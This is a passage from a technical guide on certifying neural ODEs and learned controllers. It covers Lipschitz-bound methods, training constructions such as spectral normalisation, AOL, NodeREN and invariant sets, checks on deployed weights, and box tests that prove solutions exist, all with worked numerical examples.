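A local Lipschitz bound needs a separate proof that trajectories stay in the region, such as the b/M argument or an inward-pointing velocity along the whole boundary. It is circular to assume that a trajectory stays in the region and then use the local constant to show that it does not go far. For example, x' = x² has L = 2 on the region |x| ≤ 1. The solution starting at x(0) = 0.5 is x(t) = 1/(2 − t). It leaves the region at t = 1, after which the constant of 2 no longer applies, and goes to infinity at t = 2.

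### Choosing a method and what to ask for

| Method | Activations | Norm | Region | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Any with a known constant | Any | All states | Very low | Assumes every layer stretches by its maximum |
| Jacobian bounds | Any with known slope limits | Often infinity | Bounded | Low without splitting | Loose on large regions |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Known slope limits | Euclidean | All states, or bounded with local slopes | Minutes for a few thousand neurons | Wide or deep networks; biases |
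| ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Slope limits without opposite signs | Euclidean | All states, or a ball | Proportional to depth | Fixes multipliers one layer at a time |
| Mixed-integer programming, branch and bound | Piecewise linear | Depends on the tool | Bounded or all states | Exponential in the worst case | May not finish |

Any valid upper bound will do if it is small enough for the guarantee the auditor needs, so the auditor can reasonably start with the rescaled product of norms and stop there if it suffices. If it does not, LipSDP-Neuron is the natural next step for a network of up to a few thousand neurons, and ECLipsE for a deeper one. Local methods are worth using when the system provably stays in a small region. Xu and Sivaranjani advise starting with CF and moving to Fast or Acc if the bound is too loose, and prefer global ECLipsE for large regions, where local information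 adds little. Exact methods suit small ReLU controllers, particularly those with few inputs. A developer who can still retrain the network can also build it to satisfy a chosen bound.

A single number in a report is not enough for an auditor to rely on. The developer should supply:

- the function that the bound covers, whether the network alone or the closed loop, with the deployed weights and any scaling of inputs and outputs;
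- the norm, the units of the state variables and the exact region, since changing any of them can change L;
- the name and version of the method, which would reveal a greedy SeqLip estimate or a LipSDP-Network result;
- the slope limits and the multipliers, so that the auditor can check the matrix condition without repeating the optimisation;
- the largest Jacobian norm found by search, and the state where it occurs.

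The multipliers matter because SDP solvers work in finite precision and sometimes return a solution that narrowly violates the condition. Xu and Sivaranjani's code tests for this at every layer and switches to a simpler variant if the test fails. The auditor can quickly check the rest using the Jacobian norm. For the test case, the developer would report an upper bound of 2.89 and a lower bound of 2.88, which comes from a search that reached the state (0, 3). A tighter method could therefore reduce the upper bound by at most 0.01.

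## Building the bound into the model

During training, a developer can discourage large Lipschitz constants or consider only networks that satisfy a chosen bound. Some designs also guarantee that trajectories converge or stay inside a safe set.

### Penalties

The simplest approach is to penalize the network's steepness in the training loss. For robot policies that sample actions from a probability distribution, the penalty is often the size of the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026). Earlier work on humanoid robots used such constraints mainly to reduce oscillating motion.

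A gradient penalty does not certify a Lipschitz bound because, like any search over samples, it can miss steep regions between the training states. If those states are −0.95, −0.85 and so on up to 0.95, the penalty for tanh(100x) is almost zero, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 100.

A penalty on a certified upper bound is more useful. Kuang and colleagues add μK to the loss, where K is the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. They regularly multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the target, so μ increases when K is above L*. K moves back and forth across the target during training, so the weights at a given step may not meet it. But K is a valid bound for the weights it was computed from, so the developer can save a version with K ≤ L* and the auditor can recompute K from that file.

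### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided its activation does too. Multiplying the output by ℓ then gives a network with constant at most ℓ. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies the method to walking robots.

The guarantee fails if the software divides W by an underestimate of its norm. This can happen with the power method, which measures how much W stretches one trial vector and so approaches the norm from below. Take a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and a perpendicular one by 0.9, and a unit starting vector with a component of 0.1 in the first direction. After five rounds the estimate is 0.908. If this happens in each of ten layers, the product of the normalised matrices' norms is 2.6 instead of 1.

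The vector can also get stuck on a single coordinate, however much the other weights change. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) reports this for batch normalisation, which scales each coordinate separately. Adding a small perturbation to the vector at every round avoided the problem.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. Their method starts with G₁ = W and computes Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ, which squares every singular value (the factors by which W stretches its principal directions). The square root of the sum of the squared entries of Gₜ, called its Frobenius norm, is at least its largest singular value. Taking the appropriate root gives

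‖W‖ ≤ ‖Gₜ‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ σᵢ^(2ᵗ))^(1/2ᵗ),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. The largest one dominates the sum as t grows. For the matrix W of the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), both singular values are 1.5, and the first three bounds are 2.12, 1.78 and 1.64. The tenth is 1.501.

In the paper's tests, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in under 12 rounds, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. The code rescales the matrices to avoid overflow, and the result is an upper bound only if the code undoes the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method to other matrix norms, and the same caveat applies.

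A developer can train with the power method and then divide each final matrix by its Gram bound. For convolutional layers, the norm must be that of the whole convolution. A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a matrix and use that matrix's norm, which can be too small. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) has norm 1.73 as a matrix, but with circular padding the convolution triples a constant signal.

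### A layer that satisfies the bound for all weights

A direct parametrisation computes the layer's weights from free parameters in such a way that every choice of the parameters satisfies the bound. Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL), one of the designs that Kuang and colleagues compare, has a short proof. Let V be any matrix, let A = VᵀV, and let tᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|. The layer uses the matrix M, obtained by dividing column i of V by √tᵢ. (A column of zeros stays zero.)

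For any vector h, write gᵢ = hᵢ/√tᵢ, so that Mh = Vg. Then

|Mh|² = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ gᵢ gⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| (gᵢ² + gⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ tᵢ gᵢ² = |h|².

The inequality holds because 2|gᵢgⱼ| ≤ gᵢ² + gⱼ², and the next step uses the symmetry of A. So ‖M‖ ≤ 1. Adding a bias and applying ReLU or tanh does not raise the constant, so the layer x ↦ relu(Mx + b) is 1-Lipschitz for every V and b.

In the test case, this gives the family x' = −2x + 1.5M tanh(x). Every member has L ≤ 3.5, and gradient descent can change V freely. Choosing V = W gives back the original equation, because WᵀW = 2.25I and M = W/1.5.

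AOL needs only sums of absolute values. Convex Potential Layers compute h − (2/‖W‖²) W relu(Wᵀh + b), which is 1-Lipschitz only if the code does not underestimate ‖W‖. Sandwich layers parametrise the networks that LipSDP can certify, so they account for some of the cancellation that products of norms leave out.

### NodeREN: convergence for every choice of weights

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast trajectories separate, but it can't make them converge. Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, build convergence into a model called NodeREN. Without inputs and biases, its equations are

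x' = Ax + Bw, w = σ(v), v = Cx + Dw,

where the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1. The matrix D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, so each hidden unit depends only on earlier ones. The vector field is globally Lipschitz for any weights, so a unique solution always exists. An auditor who wants the constant itself should not copy the paper's final formula, which uses the norms of the rows of B where the argument needs the columns.

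The model is contracting, meaning that the gap between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially, if the matrix

[[−AᵀP − PA, −CᵀΛ − PB], [−ΛC − BᵀP, 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ]]

is positive definite for some positive definite P and some diagonal Λ with positive entries. P defines the distance that shrinks, and Λ contains multipliers like those in LipSDP. The test case has A = −2I, B = W, C = I and D = 0, and it meets the condition with P = I and Λ = 1.5I.

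Solving for P and Λ at every training step would be slow, so the method works backwards. It forms H = XᵀX + εI from a free matrix X. H is always positive definite, and the method picks the weights that make the matrix above equal to H. With one state and one hidden unit, the developer chooses C and P > 0 freely and sets

Λ = H₂₂/2, A = −H₁₁/(2P), B = −(H₁₂ + CΛ)/P.

Ordinary gradient descent on the free parameters then produces a contracting model at every step, even if training stops early.

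Martinelli and colleagues tested a model with four states and about 150 parameters on a simulated damped pendulum. The model learned from 200 noisy recordings of three seconds each, sampled at irregular times. A version without the constraint could become unstable when they ran it beyond three seconds. The contracting model predicted the motion more accurately over eight seconds, but the pendulum was itself stable, and no contracting model can represent a system with two resting states.

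A second version of NodeREN is dissipative, which limits how much its inputs can affect its outputs. One choice of settings guarantees a gain of at most γ, which means that for two runs from the same state, the integral of the squared output difference is at most γ² times that of the squared input difference. These models are also contracting. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Klein, Kannapinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that guarantees global stability by modelling how a system stores and loses energy.

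The NodeREN certificate covers the continuous equation, and the paper warns that a solver may not preserve the certified property. Contraction also does not limit L. The equation x' = −100x is contracting and has L = 100, but Euler's method with a step size of 0.05 multiplies its state by −4 at every step.

### FI-ODE: staying inside a set

To meet many safety requirements, the state only has to stay within certain limits. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) trains neural ODEs to have such a set, made up of all states with V(x) ≤ c. For control, V(x) = xᵀPx, and the set is an ellipsoid. The set is forward invariant if the vector field f is Lipschitz and ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever V(x) = c, which means that no velocity on the boundary points outwards.

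If the system's parameters may be off by up to ε, the paper's theorem requires

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −ε L_V L_f

on the boundary, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and L_f that of the vector field with respect to the parameters. This is where a small Lipschitz constant helps, because it reduces the margin that training has to achieve.

The training loss penalises violations at sampled states, with more samples near the boundary and with parameters chosen to provoke violations. Huang and colleagues point out that zero loss on the samples is not a certificate, so after training they cover the whole boundary with a grid and use the network verifier CROWN to check a small region around each grid point.

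They tested this on a model of a segway, a self-balancing vehicle with three state variables, allowing each parameter an error of 2%. A good bound on L_f for the closed loop was hard to obtain, so they verified the sign of ∇V · f directly for all allowed parameters. The certificate succeeded, and all 1,000 trajectories in an adversarial test stayed inside, compared with 92.8% for a standard robust linear controller. When trained without the adversarial parameters, the controller was certified only for exact parameters, and 31.1% of its trajectories escaped in the adversarial test.

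The method also works for image classifiers, where the set contains the states that give the correct class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the Lipschitz restriction lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 82.8% to 78.3% and raised the share of images with a robustness certificate from 0% to 42.3%.

### Invariant polytopes

A grid over the boundary becomes too large when there are many states. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) replaces the grid with one calculation per face of a polytope, a set with flat faces. Each calculation uses interval arithmetic to find an upper bound on the outward velocity over the whole face and all allowed disturbances. If no bound is positive, the polytope is forward invariant.

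Their example is a mass pushed by a force, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = u. No box around the origin is invariant under any controller, because at the corner where both coordinates are positive, x₁ is increasing. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, cutting the corners off the box works. Let x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all lie between −1 and 1. We check three faces, and the other three follow by symmetry:

- Where x₁ = 1, the limit on the sum gives x₂ ≤ 0, so x₁' ≤ 0.
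- Where x₂ = 1, x₁ is at least −1, so x₂' = −2x₁ − 3 ≤ −1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The interval method proves an inward speed of only 4/3 on the last face, which is still enough.

The training loss sums the amounts by which these bounds exceed a small negative threshold. This penalty is like the one in FI-ODE, but it covers whole faces of the polytope. When it reaches zero, the polytope is certified, apart from rounding errors.

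On the segway with the same 2% errors, Harapanahalli and Coogan report 11 seconds of training after 139 seconds of compilation, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE. Their certificate only applies if the vehicle starts inside the certified set, which had a volume of 0.0015, about a hundredth of FI-ODE's 0.158. They suspect the set is smaller because their method fixes the polytope's shape in advance, while FI-ODE adjusts its ellipsoid during training.

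The second test was a platoon of vehicles that share one controller, with errors of up to 10% in their acceleration. Training took 7 seconds for 4 vehicles and 1,040 seconds for 28, which have 56 state variables. The loss contained no other goal, so the test shows that the method scales, but not how well the vehicles would drive. The segway and platoon proofs assume continuous feedback, so a sample-and-hold controller would need a separate proof.

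Other recent methods also train for certificates. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* penalises the size of the enclosures it computes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a controller together with a function like V. They use Lipschitz networks whose bounded higher derivatives speed up verification. They tested the method in simulation on six systems.

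### What a small bound rules out

Consider the unstable plant x' = 3x + u with a controller u = p(x) whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2. For two trajectories with x > y,

x' − y' = 3(x − y) + p(x) − p(y) ≥ (3 − 2)(x − y).

The gap grows at least as fast as eᵗ, whatever the network has learned. An error of 0.001 reaches 1 within about 6.9 time units. No controller within the limit can stabilise this plant, because that requires a feedback gain above 3.

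The controller u = −4x stabilises the plant x' = 3x + u, and the resulting closed loop x' = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the closed-loop formula gives 7, because it doesn't account for the cancellation between 3x and −4x. A developer who required this bound to stay below 6 during training would exclude every stabilising controller.

A small L also limits how fast a system can correct errors. The distance between two trajectories can shrink no faster than e^(−Lt), so reducing an error a hundredfold within half a second requires L ≥ 9.2 per second. L also limits which input-output maps a neural ODE can represent. Over one unit of time, the map x ↦ 10x requires L ≥ ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The map x ↦ −x is impossible in one dimension for any L, because trajectories would have to cross. Martinelli and colleagues avoid such crossings by giving the model extra state variables that start at zero.

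### Measured trade-offs

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent hardware test in *Neural-ESO*. In their system, a network predicts the force that the air near the ground exerts on a landing quadrotor, and a conventional observer corrects the prediction. Their stability proof requires the control and observer gains to exceed thresholds that rise with the network's Lipschitz constant. They used spectral normalisation to train the network at four different Lipschitz bounds and measured the remaining height error, first in the training conditions and then with a slope near the landing zone.

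| Lipschitz bound of the network | Mean error, training conditions (cm) | Mean error, slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

The tightest bound made the network too weak to learn the force, and the loosest made it too sensitive to noise. Between these extremes, the better choice depends on whether the drone will fly in familiar conditions. The slope results for a bound of 1.0 come from five landings with a standard deviation of 2.07 cm, so the exact ranking on the slope is uncertain. At a bound of 0.2, the error in training conditions was 2.73 cm, against 2.49 cm for a controller that uses a network without the observer. This contradicts the paper's claim that every bound below 2.0 beats that controller.

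The effect is smaller in image classification. Kuang and colleagues trained six kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network on handwritten digits, with bounds from 10 to 100. With Sandwich layers, the training loss was about 20,000 times as high at a bound of 10 as at 100, but test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Raising the bound mostly made the networks more confident on examples they already classified correctly.

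The choice of architecture mattered more. AOL's simple formula led to the highest training loss at all ten limits. In a harder task, the networks had to compress and reconstruct images with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The established Lipschitz designs did no better, or barely better, than principal component analysis, a linear method. A new activation that outputs both the sine and the cosine of its input had a training error 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis.

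*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trains policies to imitate an expert under a global Lipschitz bound. Its theory predicts a trade-off, since a smoother policy may copy the expert less exactly, but it found no significant loss of performance in practice. The University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* describes work in which constraining a model to be dissipative improved its predictions for new kinds of input.

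Theory also gives a reason to expect a benefit from a smaller Lipschitz constant. In *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Verma and Kumar (2025) bound the gap between a neural ODE's error on training data and its error on new data, and their bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant times the time span. The bound is an upper limit, so a large constant does not prove that a model will generalise badly.

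These results suggest that a moderate bound often reduces performance only slightly, but none of them gives a rule for choosing the bound. For an unstable plant, the developer should first work out the minimum gain needed to stabilize it and reject any bound below that.

### Checking the deployed model

A construction guarantees the weights that it computes. The deployed file may contain different ones, because developers often round, prune or retrain a network afterwards. The auditor should therefore check the matrices in the deployed file:

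- For spectral normalisation or AOL, compute a Gram bound for each matrix and multiply the results, including any scaling of inputs and outputs.
- For NodeREN, obtain P and Λ from the developer and test whether the contraction matrix is still positive definite.
- For an invariant set, repeat the boundary check with the deployed weights.

The effect of scaling on the Lipschitz constant is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues normalised their network's inputs and outputs, as is common. If a network has constant 1 between normalised quantities, and the code divides its inputs by 0.1 and multiplies its outputs by 5, the constant in physical units is 50.

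Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If no weight changes by more than e, the norm of a matrix with m rows and n columns changes by at most e√(mn). With 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, e is about 0.004, and the norm of a 100 by 100 matrix could rise from 1 to 1.39. For four such layers, the product of the norms could rise from 1 to 3.8. Rounding errors rarely combine to produce the largest possible increase, so computing the norms of the rounded matrices usually gives a much better bound. If the hardware also rounds the signals between layers, the auditor has to treat that rounding as a disturbance, like a rounded output.

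Pruning sets some weights to zero. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that this cannot raise the Lipschitz bound it uses for policies, but pruning can raise other bounds. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] has spectral norm 1.41, and replacing −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62. Pruning can also stop a system from converging even as it lowers the Lipschitz bound. Removing the term −2x from the test case reduces the bound to 1.5, but the trajectories then circle the origin forever.

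*Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) instead bounds how far pruning can move a controller's output at any state in a given region. Multiplying this bound by L_gu gives a value of ε for the earlier model-error bound (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1), as long as the trajectories stay in that region.

Fine-tuning preserves the guarantee if it changes the free parameters and recomputes the weights from them. With AOL, the developer would train V. If the developer instead adds a correction Δ directly to the matrix M, the norm can reach 1 + ‖Δ‖. Zhang and colleagues used the same training procedure, including the normalisation, to retrain their network on 30 seconds of fast flight near the ground, and the height error fell from 4.09 to 0.89 cm. The retrained network has new weights, so its certificate still needs a new check.

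## Turning the bounds into a guaranteed existence time

The theorem guarantees that a solution exists for time min(a, b/M), where a and b are the time and distance within which the auditor has checked the vector field f, and M is the highest speed |f| there. If f doesn't depend on time, the guaranteed time is b/M. To compute it, the auditor chooses b, bounds |f| over the ball of radius b around the starting state x₀, and divides b by that bound, then tries other values of b to find a longer guaranteed time.

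### Bounding the speed

An auditor can bound the speed by passing the whole ball, or a box that contains it, through the network one layer at a time, as for the Jacobian bounds. A quicker bound uses the Lipschitz constant: M ≤ |f(x₀)| + Lb. But the ratio b/(|f(x₀)| + Lb) stays below 1/L however large b is, so using this bound reintroduces the 1/L limit that the theorem avoids. If the network ends in a tanh layer and nothing else enters the equation, the layer-by-layer bound on M doesn't grow with b, and the auditor can make b/M as long as they like by increasing b.

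L affects the guaranteed existence time only if the auditor uses it to bound M. The earlier example x' = tanh(100x) shows that a large L need not shorten this time. The equation x' = 50 has the smallest possible L, 0, but with b = 1 the theorem guarantees a solution for only 0.02 time units, and the solution does leave the ball at that moment. Clipping helps the training equation of Marion and colleagues partly because it limits the speed everywhere, so the weights cannot reach infinity in finite time.

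### A single neuron that blows up

A squared-ReLU neuron outputs x² for positive x, so a neural ODE with one such neuron can represent x' = x². Start it at x = 1. Within distance b the speed is at most (1 + b)², so the guaranteed time is

b/(1 + b)².

For x′ = x² with x(0) = 1, applying the theorem to a ball of radius b around the start guarantees a solution up to time b/(1 + b)². This is 0.22 for b = 0.5, 0.25 for b = 1 and 0.19 for b = 3. The guaranteed time is short for a small ball because the solution could leave it quickly, and for a large ball because the speed bound must cover states where x² is large. No single application of the theorem to a ball around the start guarantees more than the 0.25 obtained with b = 1, while the true solution, 1/(1 − t), exists until it goes to infinity at t = 1.

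The auditor can restart from the state reached at 0.25. The University of Washington notes show that, from any x₀ > 0, the best choice is b = x₀, which guarantees existence for time 1/(4x₀). The solution blows up after time 1/x₀, so each restart covers a quarter of the time that remains. The steps end at 0.25, 0.4375, 0.578 and so on. They reach about 0.99 after sixteen steps and never pass 1.

That calculation assumes that the auditor knows the exact state at each restart. If they know only that the state is still in the ball, they have to allow for x = 2 after the first step, x = 4 after the second, and so on. The steps then last 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never reaches 0.5, which is half of the solution's lifetime.

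Ehrhardt and colleagues use squared-ReLU networks in generative neural ODEs because these networks can approximate a function and its first derivatives together. The lemma behind their density formula assumes that the field is globally Lipschitz, but squared-ReLU networks generally aren't. They also assume that the field is tangent to the boundary of a bounded domain. This would keep trajectories inside the domain, but an auditor has to check that the trained network has this property.

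### Why the test case never runs out of time

In the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), the field f is zero at the origin, so L ≤ 3.5 gives |f(x)| ≤ 3.5|x|. Every state within distance b of the starting point (1, 0) has length at most 1 + b. With b = 1, the speed is therefore at most 7, and the guaranteed existence time is 1/7.

When restarting from a state of length r, the auditor can choose b = r. The speed is then at most 3.5 × 2r, so r cancels and b/M is again 1/7. Thirty-five steps cover 5 time units. The auditor doesn't need to know the state precisely, because each step still lasts 1/7 even if the bound on the state's length doubles at every step, to about 3 × 10¹⁰ after 35 steps. With the tighter bound L ≤ 2.89, each step lasts 0.173, and 29 steps are enough.

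Varolin states that if a field doesn't depend on time, its solutions exist for all time if and only if some fixed positive existence time works from every starting state. The test case has such a time, but no fixed time works for x' = x², because the guaranteed time 1/(4x₀) shrinks to zero as x₀ grows.

The restart proof by Gao and colleagues takes the norm of the random weight matrix to be about √n. For a large square matrix with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, the norm is close to 2√n, so their time step should be half as long. Their conclusion still holds, because repeating a step of fixed length eventually covers any finite time horizon. An auditor with a trained model should compute the norm of the actual matrix.

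### Linear growth

The test case illustrates a condition that is easier to meet than a global Lipschitz bound. Suppose f is locally Lipschitz and

|f(t, x)| ≤ A + B|x|

for all states, with B > 0. The state's length then grows at a rate of at most A + B|x|, and Grönwall's inequality gives

|x(t)| ≤ e^(Bt)|x₀| + (A/B)(e^(Bt) − 1).

This bound may be very large, but it is finite at every time. The University of Washington notes prove that a solution can end at a finite time only if it leaves every closed, bounded region on which the equation is defined. The bound rules that out, so the solution exists for all time.

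Every globally Lipschitz field that doesn't depend on time grows at most linearly, with A = |f(0)| and B = L. The converse is false, and self-attention is a counterexample. It has no global Lipschitz constant, but each of its outputs is a weighted average of linear transforms of the tokens, so the output's norm is at most the norm of the transform times the norm of the longest token. A neural ODE whose vector field is a self-attention layer therefore has exactly one solution for all time from each initial state, although bounding how fast two of its trajectories separate requires first bounding the tokens.

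*Quantitative Flow Approximation Properties of Narrow Neural ODEs* (2025) derives linear-growth bounds for networks with ReLU or sigmoid units and weights that jump at fixed times. Many controlled plants also satisfy linear-growth bounds. For example, the ARCH-COMP pendulum does when its torque is held constant between samples, so a solution exists through every sampling period for any finite torque the network outputs.

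If the vector field grows even slightly faster than linearly, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the solution of x' = x^1.01 with x(0) = 1 blows up at t = 100.

### What to use for polynomial plants

Polynomial plants often contain squares and products, which grow faster than linearly. Whether their solutions blow up depends on the direction of the vector field as well as its size, so the auditor needs an argument that accounts for both. For example, solutions of x' = x³ blow up from any positive start, while solutions of x' = −x³ settle towards zero.

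Tan and Platzer (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations*, give an example in the plane that does both:

u' = −v − u(1/4 − u² − v²), v' = u − v(1/4 − u² − v²).

Let s = u² + v². The rotation terms cancel and leave s' = 2s(s − 1/4), so s decreases inside the disc of radius 1/2, stays constant on its edge, and grows outside it. The disc is therefore an invariant region, and every solution that starts in it exists for all time. From (1, 0), the solution blows up at t = 2 ln(4/3), about 0.58. A solution that starts just outside the disc, with s = 0.26, blows up at about t = 6.5, so a simulation of 5 time units could miss the blow-up.

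An invariant region can guarantee that a polynomial plant's solutions exist for all time, as linear growth does for a network. The auditor may already have such a region, because the ellipsoids and polytopes that some training methods certify for safety also prove existence for all time, provided the field is Lipschitz on them. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes sets in which some input can always keep the state, for a known plant plus a neural correction. Its model is in discrete time, so for a continuous-time plant the auditor would still have to show that a solution exists between the steps.

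A Lyapunov function can supply the region. This is a function V that grows without limit as the state does and that never increases along trajectories. Each set V ≤ c is then bounded and invariant. For existence alone V may even increase, as long as it stays finite at every finite time. Take a rigid body with moments of inertia 4, 2 and 1, whose angular velocities under torques u₁, u₂ and u₃ follow

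ω₁' = (ω₂ω₃ + u₁)/4, ω₂' = (−3ω₁ω₃ + u₂)/2, ω₃' = 2ω₁ω₂ + u₃.

Let V = 4ω₁² + 2ω₂² + ω₃², twice the kinetic energy. In the derivative of V, the product terms sum to 2ω₁ω₂ω₃(1 − 3 + 2) = 0, which leaves V' = 2ω · u. If the length of the controller's torque vector never exceeds U, then √V grows at a rate of at most U, so the angular velocities cannot blow up in finite time, whatever the network's weights. A bound on M over a ball does not use this cancellation, because it allows for all three products pushing the state outwards at once. The orientation coordinates need a separate check.

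Blow-up in a plant model often comes from using a formula outside the range it was meant for. For example, the air drag model v' = −0.0001v² slows a car that moves forwards, but if the car rolls backwards, v is negative and the same term speeds it up. Starting from v = −40, the speed becomes infinite after 250 time units. No real car does this, but Tan and Platzer argue that existence should still be proved, because otherwise every later result about the model depends on an unproved hypothesis. They found subtle errors in several published arguments that a system reaches its goal, and many of those arguments become sound if solutions exist for all time.

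### The box test

For most learned systems a computer has to do the work, and a box is easier to handle than a ball. Let X₀ be a box of starting states, B a larger box and h a length of time. Let F(B) be a box that contains every velocity f takes in B. If

X₀ + [0, h] F(B) ⊆ B,

then every start in X₀ has a solution up to time h, and the solution stays in B throughout. The left-hand side contains every state that a start in X₀ can reach by moving for at most h at velocities in F(B).

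The reason is again the Picard operator, which takes a curve in B and integrates the velocities along it. The displacement at time t is t times an average of velocities in F(B). A box contains every average of its own points, so the new curve stays in the left-hand side, and hence in B. In the theorem, the limit of b/M on h keeps the new curve in the region. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, use a version of this test that does not limit h to 1/L.

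The box test uses the direction of motion as well as the speed, which is all that M bounds. For the test case from (1, 0), let x₁ range from 0.42 to 1 and x₂ from −0.28 to 0. Over this box, x₁' lies between −2.41 and −0.84, and x₂' between −1.15 and −0.03. With h = 0.24, x₁ can fall by at most 0.578 and x₂ by at most 0.275, and neither can rise. Both stay in the box, so the test passes with a step well above 1/7. A box from −10 to 10 in both coordinates passes with h = 0.41, but it gives very little information about where the state is.

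### Finding the box

The test needs a candidate for B, and any guess is acceptable because the test decides whether it works. Alexandre dit Sandretto (2020), in *Validated simulation of ODEs*, presents the test as the first half of a two-step method. The first half finds a box and a step length. The second uses them to compute a tighter set for the state at the end of the step, from which the next step begins. A simple version of the first half runs as follows:

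1. Choose a trial step h and propose B = X₀ + [0, h] F(X₀), widened a little.
2. Compute B' = X₀ + [0, h] F(B), rounding outwards.
3. If B' lies inside B, accept h. The solution stays in B' as well, which may be smaller.
4. If not, replace B with a box that contains B', widened a little, and test again.
5. After a few failures, halve h and start over.

Take x' = x² from x = 1 with h = 0.2, widening each proposal by 10%. All velocities are positive, so the lower end of the box stays at 1. The first proposal ends at 1.22 and its image at 1.298, so the test fails. The second also fails, because it ends at 1.327 and its image at 1.352. The third passes, because it ends at 1.388 and its image at 1.385. With h = 0.3 no box would pass, because its upper end u would have to satisfy 1 + 0.3u² ≤ u, which has no real solution. The longest step the test can accept is 0.25, as before.

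Taylor terms allow longer steps. Zhang and Yap evaluate the first k terms of the solution's Taylor series (orders 0 to k − 1) on the starting box, where they are accurate, and use the larger box B only for the remainder. With k = 1, this is the test above. For x' = x² starting at x = 1, the longest step rises to 0.297 with k = 2 and to about 0.42 with k = 10. Qian and Platzer (2026) treat the same equation in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, using a polynomial plus an error interval instead of the box.

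Zhang and Yap also improve on choosing h by trial. They build B for the whole remaining time H, with a margin ε, and bound the remainder coefficient over B by M. The box is then valid for h = min(H, (ε/M)^(1/k)). For k = 1, (ε/M)^(1/k) is b/M with b = ε. They halve H until it no longer exceeds h. Implementations should follow their lemma and not the printed pseudocode, which sets M to the width of the coefficient's range instead of its largest absolute value. For x' = 1 with k = 1, that width is zero, and the code would accept a step of any length.

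For neural ODEs a formula can replace the search. In the largest-coordinate norm, a box of radius r around x₀ passes if h(|f(x₀)| + Lr) ≤ r, and the smallest such radius is

r = h|f(x₀)|/(1 − hL).

This requires hL < 1. *Taylor-Lagrange Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) gives a closed-form box under a similar condition, with an extra factor of √n for n states. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) derives a step limit for systems with control inputs and partly unknown dynamics. The formula is fast and suits training, but it limits every step to less than 1/L, so an auditor whose steps are too short should go back to the search.

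### Making a local Lipschitz bound usable

A local Lipschitz bound needs a separate proof that trajectories stay in B. The box test also provides this proof, without assuming its conclusion.

For x' = x², let the initial states range from 1 to 1.1 and let B be the interval from 1 to 2. The test passes for h = 0.225, since 1.1 + 0.225 × 4 = 2. The Lipschitz constant on B is 4, although x² has no global Lipschitz constant. Grönwall's inequality therefore applies up to time h, and it shows that two solutions starting 0.1 apart are at most 0.246 apart at that time. The true gap is 0.171. For the test case, the box that passed with h = 0.24 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.71, slightly below the global 2.89.

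The auditor therefore has to find B before computing L on it. If the next step needs a different box, the auditor has to compute a new L on that box, and the growth factors of the two steps multiply.

### When the test keeps failing

Sometimes the algorithm halves h repeatedly and barely advances. The cause may be the equation, the bounds or the arithmetic.

Stiffness is the most harmless cause. A stiff equation has a component that decays much faster than the motion of interest. For x' = −100x, the solution exists for all time, but no box passes with h above 0.01, because the test allows for the state moving at its initial speed throughout the step. Covering 5 time units therefore takes at least 500 steps. With stiffness, the step length levels off at a small constant and the boxes don't grow. An invariant region avoids the problem. In this example, solutions that start between −1 and 1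 stay there, so they exist for all time.

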